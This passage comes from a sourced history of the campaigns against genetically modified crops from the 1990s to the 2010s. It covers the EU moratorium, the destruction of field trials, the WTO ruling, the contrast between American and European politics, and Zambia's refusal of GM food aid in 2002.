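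The institutions had a good scientific case and handled it badly. They had silenced a respected researcher, described an experiment he had never done and blamed him for the confusion. To people who had lived through the BSE crisis, this looked like another attempt to hide bad news about food. The *Guardian* called Pusztai a whistleblower, and the *Independent* declared him "vindicated" because of a statement by scientists who had repeated none of his work. Two weeks later, Dixon (1999) complained in the *BMJ* article *The paradoxes of genetically modified foods* that a climate of mistrust was obscuring the subject. Moore (1999) reported that many eminent scientists had attacked Pusztai while the British Medical Association and the Prince of Wales celebrated him.

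Pusztai remained a hero to opponents of GM food. In 2005 the Federation of German Scientists gave him a whistleblower award. GMWatch's obituary, *A meticulous scientist who woke up the world*, credits him with alerting the public to the dangers of GM crops and treats the toxic effects on his rats as established.

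## Destroyed crop trials, supermarket withdrawals and the European moratorium, 1997 to 2006

In January 1997 the European Commission approved a Bt maize from the Swiss company Novartis after ministers failed to reach a decision. France was the only member state that had supported it. Governments could still ban the maize provisionally at home under Article 16 of the 1990 directive. Austria did so in February, and Luxembourg followed. In April more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering. Italy's health minister also temporarily banned growing Bt maize that year. According to *The history of GM crops in Italy* (Defez, Errigo and colleagues, 2024), the stated worry was that insects other than the target pests might become resistant and disrupt the ecosystem.

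A government was supposed to have evidence of risk before it used Article 16. In December 1999 Michael Mann of Reuters reported that the EU's top scientific committee had found no new evidence to support Austria's bans on two kinds of maize, but that the Commission was unlikely to take legal action soon against Austria, Luxembourg or France. Other governments could see that defying an approval had few consequences.

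### The supermarkets withdraw

In March 1998 Iceland, a British supermarket chain known for frozen food, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Iceland controlled the recipes for these products, so it could do this without a new law as long as it found suppliers who could keep conventional soya apart from GM soya. Most of the larger chains waited a year. After the newspaper campaigns of February 1999, Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's made similar promises in March, and Sainsbury's joined retailers in other European countries to find non-GM supplies. Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé followed by the end of April.

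The chains had good commercial reasons to drop GM soya. It tasted no better to shoppers, so a chain that dropped it lost few sales and avoided the risk of boycotts and bad headlines. Each withdrawal also made the next one easier by enlarging the market for certified non-GM soya. Most chains said they were responding to their customers and did not claim that the food was unsafe.

The supermarket withdrawals mostly excluded meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed. Europe kept importing that feed in huge quantities. According to Defez and colleagues, about 83 percent of the soya Europe uses is GM, and Italy alone consumes 5,000 tonnes a day.

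### The declarations of June 1999

EU environment ministers met in Luxembourg in June 1999 to revise the 1990 directive. *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, a document from the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget), reproduces two statements from the meeting. In one, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would seek to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. In the other, Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said they would authorise nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment. Read literally, the second statement is the strong version of the precautionary principle, which no product could satisfy. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement.

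The first five countries could block approvals by themselves. Governments then had 87 weighted votes, and an approval needed 62, so any group with 26 could stop one. France and Italy had ten each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, for a total of 30.

Nobody could lawfully call this a moratorium, because the Council's lawyers had advised that ministers could not suspend the existing directive, according to a written answer in Hansard. The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that it would be a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", as Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported. The Commission could have approved crops alone after a blocked vote, as it had with the Novartis maize, but it was not willing to overrule so many governments again. The Independent quoted a Commission spokesman as saying there "isn't and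 won't be a sufficient majority for new products", and reported that the Commission had already put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a butterfly. After approving a GM crop in October 1998, the EU approved no more until 2004.

### The laws of 2001 and 2003

The five governments had asked for stricter laws, and the EU passed them in two stages. The first was Directive 2001/18, which replaced the 1990 directive in October 2002. It limited a first consent to ten years, provided for phasing out harmful antibiotic-resistance genes (which scientists use to identify cells that have taken up new DNA), and required companies to monitor a crop after approval. According to Hansard, it also set clear timetables for decisions, which the British government expected to help industry plan.

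Two regulations followed in 2003. One made the new European Food Safety Authority responsible for assessing GM food and animal feed, and the other required every business in the supply chain to record where GM material came from and where it went. Manufacturers had to label ingredients from GM crops even if they contained no detectable modified DNA, as with refined soya oil. They did not have to label food with accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent, or products from animals raised on GM feed.

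The labels were supposed to let shoppers choose, but most companies changed their recipes to avoid having to use them. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (Lucht, 2015) found that the EU had authorised more than 60 kinds of GM crop for import, yet almost no labelled products were on grocery shelves in most member states. The labelling law therefore helped to keep GM food off the shelves after supermarkets had withdrawn it. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when ministers failed to agree on a Bt sweetcorn and the Commission approved its import.

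### Lyng and the French reapers

While governments changed the rules, activists destroyed crops, most of them experimental. On 26 July 1999, 28 Greenpeace volunteers led by the group's British director, Lord Melchett, began cutting down a trial of herbicide-tolerant maize at Lyng in Norfolk. They said the maize was about to flower and its pollen would contaminate neighbouring crops. In April 2000 a jury acquitted them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage. A second jury acquitted them of criminal damage in September.

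English law excuses people who damage property to protect other property, if they honestly believe that it needs immediate protection and that their methods are reasonable. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether the maize was dangerous, and they gave no reasons.

Greenpeace regarded planting the crop outdoors as pollution in itself, so it could not accept outdoor trials as a way to study the risk. After activists destroyed an authorised trial of oilseed rape in Belgium, the EU research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, warned in April 2002 that such attacks could leave Europe unable to assess the risks at all (CORDIS, *Attacks on GMO trials could hold Europe back, says Busquin*). His argument is strongest for trials designed to measure environmental effects. Many other trials were steps towards selling a product, and the activists wanted to prevent its sale whatever the results.

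The largest campaign was in France. Kuntz's *GMO case in France* (2014), a critical account by a French plant biologist, argues that GM crops would have fared differently across Europe if France, then the continent's leading agricultural economy, had adopted them. In 1999 the farmers' leader José Bové and others destroyed GM rice in a research greenhouse in Montpellier. In 2003 activists founded the *faucheurs volontaires*, or "voluntary reapers", whose members pledged to destroy GM crops openly and without violence and to answer for it in court. They argued that pollen from GM crops would take away neighbouring farmers' choice to grow non-GM crops, that patents gave companies control over seed, and that legal protest had failed. In December 2005 a court in Orléans acquitted 49 of them on grounds of necessity, but an appeal court overturned the verdict the next year.

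The reapers also attacked medical research. In August 2005 four French ministers condemned the destruction of trials that they said were part of research on treatments for cystic fibrosis and some cancers. GMWatch's *Four pharm crop trials trashed in France* (2005) replied that the real crime was to grow drugs outdoors in maize, a common food crop. This objection was that a drug might get into food, a risk that does not depend on whether ordinary GM maize is safe to eat.

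Activists also destroyed commercial fields. French farmers planted about 493 hectares of MON 810 maize in 2005 and 21,200 in 2007, according to Defez and colleagues, and many of the fields were vandalised. The government banned the crop in 2008.

### Colmar, Rothamsted and Mezzana Bigli

The French state research institute INRA tried to prevent conflict over GM grapevines by involving opponents from the start. Tiny soil worms carry grapevine fanleaf virus, which often kills vines, and regulators had banned the chemicals growers used against the worms. Researchers developed GM rootstocks that might resist the virus. Growers could graft ordinary vines onto them, so the grapes would not be genetically modified.

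A first trial in Champagne began in 1996 and suggested that the rootstocks could delay infection by at least three years. It ended without sabotage. In 1999 the satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* ran an article about "GM bubbles in Champagne", and INRA's partners withdrew because they feared for their wine's reputation.

INRA moved the work to its own site at Colmar, in Alsace. In 2003 it set up a committee that included winegrowers, a consumer group, environmentalists, a neighbour of the site and a farmers' union, the Confédération Paysanne. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) describes how much the committee changed the trial. When a winegrower asked whether the worms might pick up a gene from the roots and spread it, the scientist in charge said the question made no sense. The chairman overruled him, and INRA buried a fine membrane under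 the plot to contain the worms. The committee also had every flower head removed from the 1,588 vines, although only 70 had GM roots. Most of its members opposed GM organisms throughout.

In September 2009 a man sawed the vines off their rootstocks. The committee voted unanimously to continue the trial, and INRA grafted new vines onto the surviving roots. In August 2010, 65 activists pulled up the whole trial. Lemaire and colleagues, who worked at INRA, concluded that nobody can fully protect a field and that some people will refuse to talk however open the process is. For the reapers, who wanted no outdoor trials, a committee whose job was to improve one could not be enough.

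In 2012 a group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would "decontaminate" a field of GM wheat at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. Scientists there had engineered the wheat to give off the scent that aphids release when alarmed, which was meant to drive aphids away and attract the wasps that prey on them. The group feared that the wheat would cross with other crops, and objected to the use of public money for GM research. The scientists appealed to the protesters in a video, and police kept the protest march away from the plants, but guarding the field cost more than the research. The wheat had worked in the laboratory, but two years of field trials found no difference in aphids or wasps between GM and ordinary wheat, according to Napier (2025), in *How to eat an idea*. Napier, a Rothamsted scientist who had also seen vandals attack trials there in the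 late 1990s, objects to calling this a failure, because the scientists got an answer to the question the trial was designed to test.

In May 2024 Italian researchers planted rice at Mezzana Bigli in Lombardy that had been gene-edited to make it less susceptible to a fungal disease. Unknown people wrecked the plot on the night of the summer solstice, but some plants recovered and produced seed. Defez and colleagues, including Vittoria Brambilla, who led the trial, report widespread public support after the attack and take it as a sign that times have changed.

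### Why field trials declined

Anyone planning a field trial of a GM crop in the EU had to notify the national authority. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) counted 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) counted 868 from the new directive's introduction in October 2002 to 2018. The annual average fell by about two-thirds, from about 165 to a little over 50.

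The often repeated fall from 264 trials in 1997 to 56 in 2002 comes from the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008), which used the EU's own database. These figures are also for notifications, not trials. After 2002, one notification covered an average of 5.8 sites over 3.8 years, and some applicants never planted anything. The year 2002 was also unusual because the EU was changing its rules, and no one submitted a notification under the new directive that year. The number had recovered to 111 by 2007, partly because new countries had joined the EU, but fell again to about ten a year from 2014 to 2018.

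The timing suggests that destruction was not the main cause of the first fall in trial applications. German government figures that GMWatch (2002) reposted give between 245 and 251 applications every year from 1996 to 1999, then 145 in 2000 and 70 in 2001. Activists were already destroying trials in the late 1990s, but applications fell sharply only after the supermarkets and governments had turned against the crops. This evidence is imperfect, because a destroyed trial still counts in the year of its application, and an attack would deter only later applications. But a Commission survey in 2002 is consistent with it. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Food biotech companies leave Europe* (2003), 39 percent of respondents, and 61 percent of private firms, had dropped GM projects in the previous four years. GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a repost of a *Nature Biotechnology*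 article, lists the top three reasons as the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Universities and public institutes more often blamed a lack of funding or doubts about whether the science would work.

In Italy, law alone was enough to stop new trials for almost 20 years. The country had about 300 trials between 1992 and 2004. A 2005 law then required official protocols for each crop before anyone could plant a GM variety, and the agriculture ministry never approved any. Activists destroyed trials in Spain too, but farmers there could grow and sell GM maize. Spain accounts for 422 of the 940 notifications that Defez and colleagues counted in the EU between 2002 and 2024.

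Destruction probably mattered more to public research than to the large companies. *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops, reports that Marcel Kuntz had by then listed more than 70 attacks on academic or government GM research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. These were few compared with the thousands of trial sites, but a university that loses one trial may lose years of work and cannot easily pay for guards. The Commission's 2008 study found that many trials had ended after vandalism. The share of notifications from research institutes fell from around half to 15 percent in five years, though rising regulatory costs could also explain this.

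France is where the destruction of trials most likely had a lasting effect. French law does not forbid field trials, but the last one took place in 2013 and nobody has applied since, according to Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*. French researchers have moved trials to Britain and Argentina. But even in France, the ban on growing GM maize had removed much of the commercial reason to test it. Lost markets and blocked approvals explain most of the fall in trials around 2000, and sabotage made it harder for public scientists to continue afterwards. These causes overlapped, because the attacks kept GM crops in the news and so put pressure on shops and ministers.

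### The British Farm Scale Evaluations

English Nature had asked for a pause on commercial planting because it worried about wildlife. The British government responded by setting up a large experiment, the Farm Scale Evaluations, and the industry agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until it was over. The experiment was meant to test whether herbicide-tolerant crops would let farmers kill so many weeds that insects and birds lost their food.

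The researchers studied beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape, using roughly 60 to 70 fields for each. They split every field in two and randomly chose which half got the GM crop. The farmer grew a conventional variety on the other half and controlled its weeds as usual. He or she sprayed the GM half with the weedkiller that the crop could survive, glyphosate for beet and glufosinate for maize and rape. Comparing two halves of one field removed most of the differences in soil, weather and farming history. The researchers then counted weeds, the seeds that fell from them, and insects and other small animals. They had calculated that about 60 fields per crop would reveal a difference of 50 percent or more.

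Some activists tried to stop this experiment as well. MayDay Rooms' *FSTs destroyed* preserves an activist network's report that 30 to 100 percent of the crop was destroyed or damaged at six of the sites. The crop at one of the six may have died because someone applied the wrong herbicide. Enough fields survived for the analysis.

The results for the three spring-sown crops appeared in October 2003. GM beet and GM spring rape had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies than the conventional crops, and GM beet also had fewer bees. Over several years, this could leave less food for farmland birds. GM maize had more weeds and more of some insects than conventional maize, largely because farmers sprayed most of the conventional maize with atrazine, a persistent weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. A later analysis found that GM maize's advantage would shrink without atrazine but probably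 not disappear. Results for winter rape followed in 2005. The GM crop had more grass weeds than the conventional crop but fewer broad-leaved weeds, whose seeds many birds eat.

The critics had been right that some GM crops could harm wildlife, which the usual food safety tests would never have shown. But the harm came from the spraying, so herbicide-tolerant crops made by ordinary breeding could have the same effect, and the GM rules did not cover them. Which crop farmers grew also affected wildlife more than whether the variety was GM or conventional. In March 2004 the government opposed the GM beet and spring rape and approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

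### The World Trade Organization ruling

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. They relied mainly on an agreement that lets a country restrict imports to protect health, provided it bases the restriction on a risk assessment and doesn't unduly delay its approvals. The WTO panel's report of September 2006 was by far the longest in the organisation's history, according to *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007).

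The EU had denied that any moratorium existed. According to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel found that the EU had applied one from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, and that this had caused undue delay. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint. But it rejected the claim that the moratorium was unlawful for lacking a scientific basis. According to InforMEA, a United Nations site on environmental law, the panel reasoned that the EU had only put off its decisions, and that a delay was not itself a health measure that needed a risk assessment.

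The national bans did have to be based on an assessment. The panel held that there was enough evidence to assess the products, and that none of the governments had based its ban on an adequate assessment. It therefore found all the bans in the case unlawful.

The panel took no position on the larger dispute. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim report, lists what it did not examine: whether GM products were safe, whether they were "like" conventional ones in trade law, and whether the EU had the right to require approval before sale. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stressed that the complainants had not challenged the EU's biosafety law, so strict regulation could continue. American officials could therefore claim victory while campaigners noted that the new laws were untouched. Canada settled with the EU in 2009 and Argentina in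 2010. The United States did not, and the US Trade Representative's page *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* lists the case as pending.

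## Why the campaigns won in Europe and lost in the United States, 1996 to 2016

American campaigners used many of the same arguments as the Europeans but had much less effect. In 1996 GM varieties made up about 2 percent of the American soybean harvest. By about 1999 they made up more than half, along with a third of the maize and cotton, according to the political scientist David Vogel (2001), in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*. Yet in August 1999 only 33 percent of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food, and fewer than 3 percent knew that any soybeans were genetically engineered.

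Timing explains part of the difference. American GM soya reached Europe when almost no farmer there grew GM crops, so campaigners only had to keep out a product that few Europeans made money from. In the United States the protests became prominent in 1999, after Cornell University researchers reported in *Nature* that Bt maize could kill monarch caterpillars in the laboratory. By then campaigners would have had to persuade farmers to give up seed they already used and food companies to change thousands of recipes. Timing does not explain why Americans had protested so little in the previous three years.

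### Whether Europe was always more cautious

Vogel's history shows that Europe's more precautionary law and culture, a common explanation for the campaigns' success there, cannot be a permanent trait. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the United States usually had the stricter rules on health and the environment. A 1958 American law banned any food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals. The American government banned the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, while British officials looked at the same evidence and allowed them. After Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, new medicines often reached German and British patients years before American ones.

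In 2001, Vogel dated the reversal to the mid-1980s. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary of his later book in The Regulatory Review, he dated it to about 1990. The reversal was uneven, since American rules on car exhaust remained stricter than European ones. A general European preference for caution therefore explains little without an account of why it grew.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, argues in *Trading Uncertainties* (Jasanoff, 2008) that each country has a "civic epistemology", a set of habits by which citizens judge whether officials know what they claim to know. Americans expect experts to defend their claims against opponents in open argument. The British want evidence that ordinary people can see for themselves, presented by people with a record of public service. Germans expect an official committee to include every important point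 of view.

Countries also differ in who pays when an innovation goes wrong. American officials treated biotechnology as a series of products and left much of the risk to private companies and buyers. Britain's National Health Service has to treat anyone a new product injures, so the British state had a reason to watch the whole process.

Jasanoff's account fits the early laws well, because the United States and Europe had chosen different rules by 1990, before the protests. It also fits some facts that a general fear of technology does not explain. Britain was permissive about embryo research but hostile to GM crops, while Americans accepted the crops and fought over stem cells. But such old habits cannot explain why France changed its position so suddenly. It was the only government that had supported the Novartis maize before the Commission approved it in January 1997, yet by June 1999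 it was helping to block all new approvals. Jasanoff herself says no single explanation is enough.

### Food scares and trust in regulators

Vogel puts more weight on a series of government failures, of which mad cow disease was the largest. French officials had let haemophiliacs receive blood contaminated with HIV, and more than 300 deaths were linked to their decisions. France also banned asbestos long after other countries. In 1999 dioxin got into Belgian food, and the scandal helped bring down the government. French ministers became so afraid of another scandal that they accepted nearly every recommendation of their new food safety agency. This could explain why France turned against GM crops even though mad cow disease had killed far fewer people there than in Britain.

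Vogel reports that the share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29 to 40 percent between 1996 and 1998. Vogel also compares the 90 percent of Americans who believed their agriculture department's statements on biotechnology with the 12 percent of Europeans who trusted their national regulators. These two figures come from different questions, so the difference between them does not measure how much more Americans trusted their regulators than Europeans did.

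The dates are a problem for this explanation. In a 1995 survey, the year before the British government linked mad cow disease to human deaths, 21 percent of American consumers called genetic engineering a serious health hazard. The figure was 85 percent in Sweden, 60 in Austria, 57 in Germany, 39 in Britain and 38 in France. Neither Sweden nor Austria had found a home-grown case of mad cow disease. In a late-1990s survey that asked about serious risks in food, the British figure was still 39 percent and the Swedish one had fallen to 65. Unless the wording of the questions hid a change, the scares did not create the European worry. More likely, they made already uneasy people angrier and less willing to accept official reassurance.

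Researchers disagree about how much European and American attitudes differed at first. *The Competing Policy Paradigms of Agricultural Biotechnology* (Graff, Hochman and colleagues, 2015) cites an analysis that found no significant difference. The 1995 figures suggest there was one, but survey answers about an unfamiliar technology depend heavily on how the survey describes it.

The scares may still explain why the split lasted. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) summarises a theory by the economist Johan Swinnen and others, in which a crisis leads a government to pass strict rules, and companies and consumers adapt to them. They then oppose any loosening, even if the crisis is long over.

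### National vetoes and Green ministers

Economists usually expect producers to beat consumers in politics, because a few companies with a lot to lose can organise more easily than millions of shoppers with a little to lose each. Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, argue that public outrage overcame consumers' disadvantage in Europe, and that the EU's many levels of government gave campaigners more places to apply pressure.

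Thomas Bernauer describes how this worked in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003). EU countries share a single market, but each kept some power to restrict GM products at home. When Austria or Denmark demanded stricter rules, governments that favored the technology could either accept them for the whole EU or risk a market in which food legal in one country was illegal in the next. They regularly accepted the stricter rules because they thought a divided market would be worse. Bernauer calls this "ratcheting up". In the United States, three federal bodies made most of the decisions and states had little power to set stricter rules, which he calls "centralized laxity".

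The theory convincingly explains how opposition in some countries became policy for the whole EU, but not where the opposition came from. Governments had had these powers since the directive of 1990, yet the EU kept approving GM crops until 1998.

Some of the political pressure came from Green parties, which joined the French government in 1997, the German one in 1998 and the Belgian one in 1999. The French environment minister, Dominique Voynet, a Green, refused to sign the consents for two GM products that had already won approval. In June 1999, five governments promised to suspend approvals, and without France's vote they could not have blocked an approval by themselves.

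Green ministers helped turn public opposition into votes in Brussels, but supermarkets would probably have withdrawn GM food without them. Britain had no Green ministers and had one of the strongest consumer revolts. Austria banned Novartis's GM maize in February 1997 without Greens in its government. France cleared GM maize from three companies in 1998, while the Green minister Dominique Voynet was in office.

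### Farmers and chemical companies

American officials often suspected that Europe was protecting its farmers from cheaper imports, but Vogel and Bernauer both reject this. European farmers grew only 6 to 12 percent of the soybeans Europe used in the late 1990s, so they had little soybean business to protect. Livestock farmers needed cheap feed, and import restrictions could only raise its price. The main French farmers' union supported the sale of Bt maize in 1996.

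The economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman look instead at the companies that sold pesticides. Bt crops replace some insecticide, and glyphosate-tolerant crops replace weedkillers other than glyphosate. According to Zilberman and colleagues, farmers' spending on agricultural chemicals fell by about 10 percent around 2000 as they spent more on GM seed. Many of the companies that lost sales were European, while Monsanto, the main winner, was American. European governments therefore had less reason to defend the technology.

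Some of the evidence for this theory is personal recollection. Zilberman (2017), in *Self-interest, the denial of climate change, and resistance to agricultural biotechnology*, remembers a Bayer official telling an American expert committee that GM crops had little potential to solve pesticide problems and that the committee should recommend more investment in chemicals. He also suspects "implicit partnerships" between chemical companies and environmental groups, but offers no evidence for them. His other example of a company hurt by Roundup Ready crops is American Cyanamid, which was American, so it does not help explain why Europe behaved differently.

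The large European chemical companies Novartis, AgrEvo, Rhône-Poulenc and Zeneca were also developing GM crops, and all had trouble selling them in Europe. Vogel found that European biotechnology companies had lobbied from the start for light regulation and against compulsory labels. They are unlikely to have encouraged a movement that was destroying their own market.

The theory is better at explaining why expensive rules survive. Graff and colleagues point out that most countries, not only European ones, regulate GM seed more like a pesticide than like ordinary seed. Large companies can afford years of safety tests that universities and small firms often cannot. Established companies can therefore tolerate rules that keep competitors out, even if they never asked for them.

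### Supermarkets and brands

The sociologist Rachel Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* that scholars of protest pay too much attention to governments and too little to the industries that protesters target. She considers the structure of the food industry a main reason the European movement succeeded. Monsanto sold seed to farmers, while retailers sold food to shoppers, and in Europe fewer chains controlled more of the retail trade than in the United States. Campaigners could frighten a few chains, which then pressured their suppliers.

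According to Bernauer, this split the industry. Biotechnology companies wanted light rules, but retailers and food manufacturers came to support stricter ones because they faced the angry shoppers. In the United States, farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers stayed united. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social movements, likewise concludes in a case study that campaigns against a technology work better where buyers can put pressure on sellers than where sellers have more power.

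The campaigners' own work mattered too. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro describe a small group of activists who cooperated across continents and were united by a shared worldview. They helped make some of the largest companies cut their investment in agriculture or sell their agricultural divisions in the late 1990s. But American activists belonged to the same networks, so skill and conviction alone cannot explain why the results differed.

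### The StarLink recall

The United States had its own GM food scandal in September 2000. StarLink was a Bt maize made by Aventis, a Franco-German company. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved it only for animal feed and industrial use, because its insect-killing protein broke down slowly in heat and in simulated digestion, both signs of a possible allergen. A coalition of campaign groups had supermarket food tested and announced that it had found StarLink in taco shells that Kraft sold under the Taco Bell brand.

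Kraft recalled the shells within days, and food companies eventually withdrew about 300 products. StarLink had grown on less than 1 percent of American maize land, but grain elevators had mixed it with other maize. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined 28 people whose symptoms fitted an allergic reaction and found no evidence that the StarLink protein was responsible. Outside advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency said the blood test used in the investigation could not completely rule out the protein as the cause. Aventis gave up its licence to sell the seed, and the agency stopped approving maize for animals only.

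The campaigners had found a real regulatory failure and, unlike mad cow disease, it involved GM food directly. Yet Congress passed no new law and farmers went on planting other GM maize. Bernauer found that the affair had caused some divisions in the alliance behind the technology, but that higher farm subsidies had eased the conflict between farmers and seed companies over lost exports. It probably also mattered that nobody was known to have died and that officials had not spent years insisting that StarLink was safe to eat. A food scare did much less damage where people still trusted the regulators and the industry stayed united.

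### The votes on labels

Labels on GM food were a more promising cause. In a *Time* poll of January 1999, 81 percent of Americans wanted them to be compulsory, but in 2002 about 70 percent of Oregon voters rejected a proposal to require them.

California voted on a similar measure, Proposition 37, in November 2012. Early polls put support at about 80 percent, according to Zilberman and colleagues. Seed and food companies then spent about $46 million opposing it, roughly five times what its supporters spent, and warned in advertisements that labels would make groceries more expensive. The measure lost with 51.4 percent against (Zilberman and colleagues give 55 percent). They conclude that many consumers had no strong preference and changed their minds when they heard about the cost. The result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the opponents won because they spent more. Washington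 narrowly rejected labels in 2013, and a second proposal in Oregon lost by 837 votes in 2014.

Campaigners did better with legislators. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food from July 2016. The state had only about 625,000 people, but national food companies did not want to print separate packets for it, and Campbell, General Mills and several others said they would label their products across the country. For a few months the United States looked rather like Europe, where one strict government could set the standard for a whole market. Bernauer had suggested in 2003 that this might happen, though he expected a large state to start it.

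Congress then overruled Vermont, which the European Commission could not easily do to Austria. A federal law signed on 29 July 2016 cancelled Vermont's labelling requirement and barred other states from imposing their own. It required companies nationwide to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, but let them do so through a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. Many campaigners regarded this form of compulsory disclosure as a defeat.

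### American successes and European animal feed

American campaigners won where a few companies feared for their reputations, and European campaigners lost where shoppers never saw the product. This is what one would expect if brands and large buyers mattered as much as Schurman argues.

In the 1990s Monsanto sold a Bt potato that resisted the Colorado potato beetle. McDonald's, the largest buyer of potatoes in the United States, decided not to use it, partly because activists threatened to picket its restaurants. A new insecticide also controlled the beetle well, so farmers had little reason to campaign for the potato. Monsanto stopped selling it in 2001.

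Foreign buyers had a similar effect on wheat. The United States exports about half its crop, and customers in Europe and Japan warned that they would refuse GM wheat. Many American farmers also opposed it because they could lose those customers. Facing this opposition, Monsanto shelved its herbicide-tolerant variety in 2004, before anyone had grown it commercially.

American opponents also gained a separate market for non-GM food. When the agriculture department proposed in 1997 to let farmers call GM crops organic, more than 275,000 people sent comments, most of them hostile, and the department dropped the idea. From 2010 the Non-GMO Project, founded by natural-food shops, put its butterfly label on thousands of products. In 2014 General Mills announced that original Cheerios no longer contained GM ingredients. Nobody sold GM oats, so the company only had to change its sources for the small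 amounts of corn starch and sugar in the cereal.

In Europe, campaigners had much less effect on animal feed, which has no brand that shoppers recognise. About 80 percent of the soybeans Europe bought from the United States went to animals. American soybean sales to the EU fell from $2.6 billion to $1 billion in the late 1990s, but the US agriculture department attributed most of the drop in 1997 and 1998 to cheaper beans from Argentina, many of which were also GM. Europe could be strict about maize because it grew nearly all it needed. The EU had approved only four GM maize varieties, compared with eleven in the United States, and the American share of its maize imports fell from 86 percent in 1995 to 12 percent in 1999.

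*Paradoxical EU agricultural policies on genetically engineered crops*, by Masip, Sabalza and colleagues, calls the resulting European legislation "fragmented, contradictory, and unworkable". European farmers could buy imported GM soya for their pigs and chickens but had no approved GM soya to plant. Worrying about a crop's effect on the countryside is consistent with accepting it as imported feed, but that does not answer the charge that the rules were unfair to these farmers.

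## Zambia's refusal of genetically modified food aid, 2002

In 2002 southern Africa had its worst food shortage in a decade, and Zambia turned away American maize because some of it was genetically modified. Critics of the campaigns against GM food often cite the refusal as proof that those campaigns caused deaths.

The shortage had several causes. Rain came at the wrong times, and in Zambia seed and fertiliser reached farmers late. The country's cereal harvest was about a third below its five-year average, according to GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit agency. Southern Province's maize harvest fell from 211,000 tonnes the year before to 63,000, according to the UN crop assessment FAO/WFP (2003). Nearly two-thirds of Zambians lived on less than a dollar a day, so many could not afford food even where traders had it.

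Reports of the number of Zambians in need range from 2.4 million to nearly 3 million, mainly because the estimate changed. FAO's *Foodcrops and Shortages* (2002) records that a new assessment raised it from 2.33 million to 2.9 million by September. The later figure may be too high, because the government later found that it had overestimated the country's population by a million.

The United States was the largest donor, and its grain companies usually mixed GM and conventional maize, so any shipment might contain both. Zambia had accepted American maize for years, and ministers at first promised that it would do so again, according to CorpWatch's *Zambia*. Some of the maize that arrived in 2002 had been meant for Zimbabwe. After Zimbabwe refused it, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN agency that distributes food aid, sent it to Zambia and other countries, as the American magazine Reason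 (2008) reported.

### From "poison" to the final refusal

By August President Levy Mwanawasa was calling the maize poison, and his government locked it away. In early September he told journalists at a UN summit in Johannesburg that his people's hunger was "no justification to give them poison". BBC News reported in *Zambia refuses GM 'poison'* (2002) that the World Health Organization had certified the grain as fit to eat. A few days before he spoke, hungry villagers had stormed a chief's palace in rural Zambia and carried off 2,000 bags of maize. People later looted several of the warehouses where the GM maize was stored.

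Mwanawasa agreed to send a delegation to study GM food. It visited the United States, South Africa and several European countries, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for the American trip. Most members were thought to oppose GM imports before they left, according to Times Higher Education's *Debate is 'suppressed' as Zambia turns down GM food*, and critics complained that the government had kept out scientists who favoured the imports. Mwananyanda Lewanika, a biochemist on the team, denied that anyone had suppressed the case for GM food. According to Mail & Guardian's *GM food refusal sets precedent* (2002), he later said that Norway, which was hostile to GM crops, had impressed the team more than South Africa, which grew them.

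The delegation concluded that scientists had not settled whether GM food was safe. It also warned that GM maize could reduce the diversity of local varieties and endanger exports to Europe, especially baby corn, honey and organic food. On 29 October the agriculture minister, Mundia Sikatana, announced the final refusal and cited the precautionary principle.

The government told the WFP to take its stock out of the country. GAO counted 19,000 tonnes already in Zambia and another 57,000 tonnes that Zambia had rejected by early November. Together, these would have fed 1.5 million people for three months.

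Zambia seems to have made one exception. According to BBC News, the WFP said in November that the government had let it mill and distribute the maize already in refugee camps. That permission is hard to reconcile with the claim that the food was poisonous. But the WFP's own evaluation the next year stated that Zambia took no GM products, milled or whole.

### Why whole grain mattered

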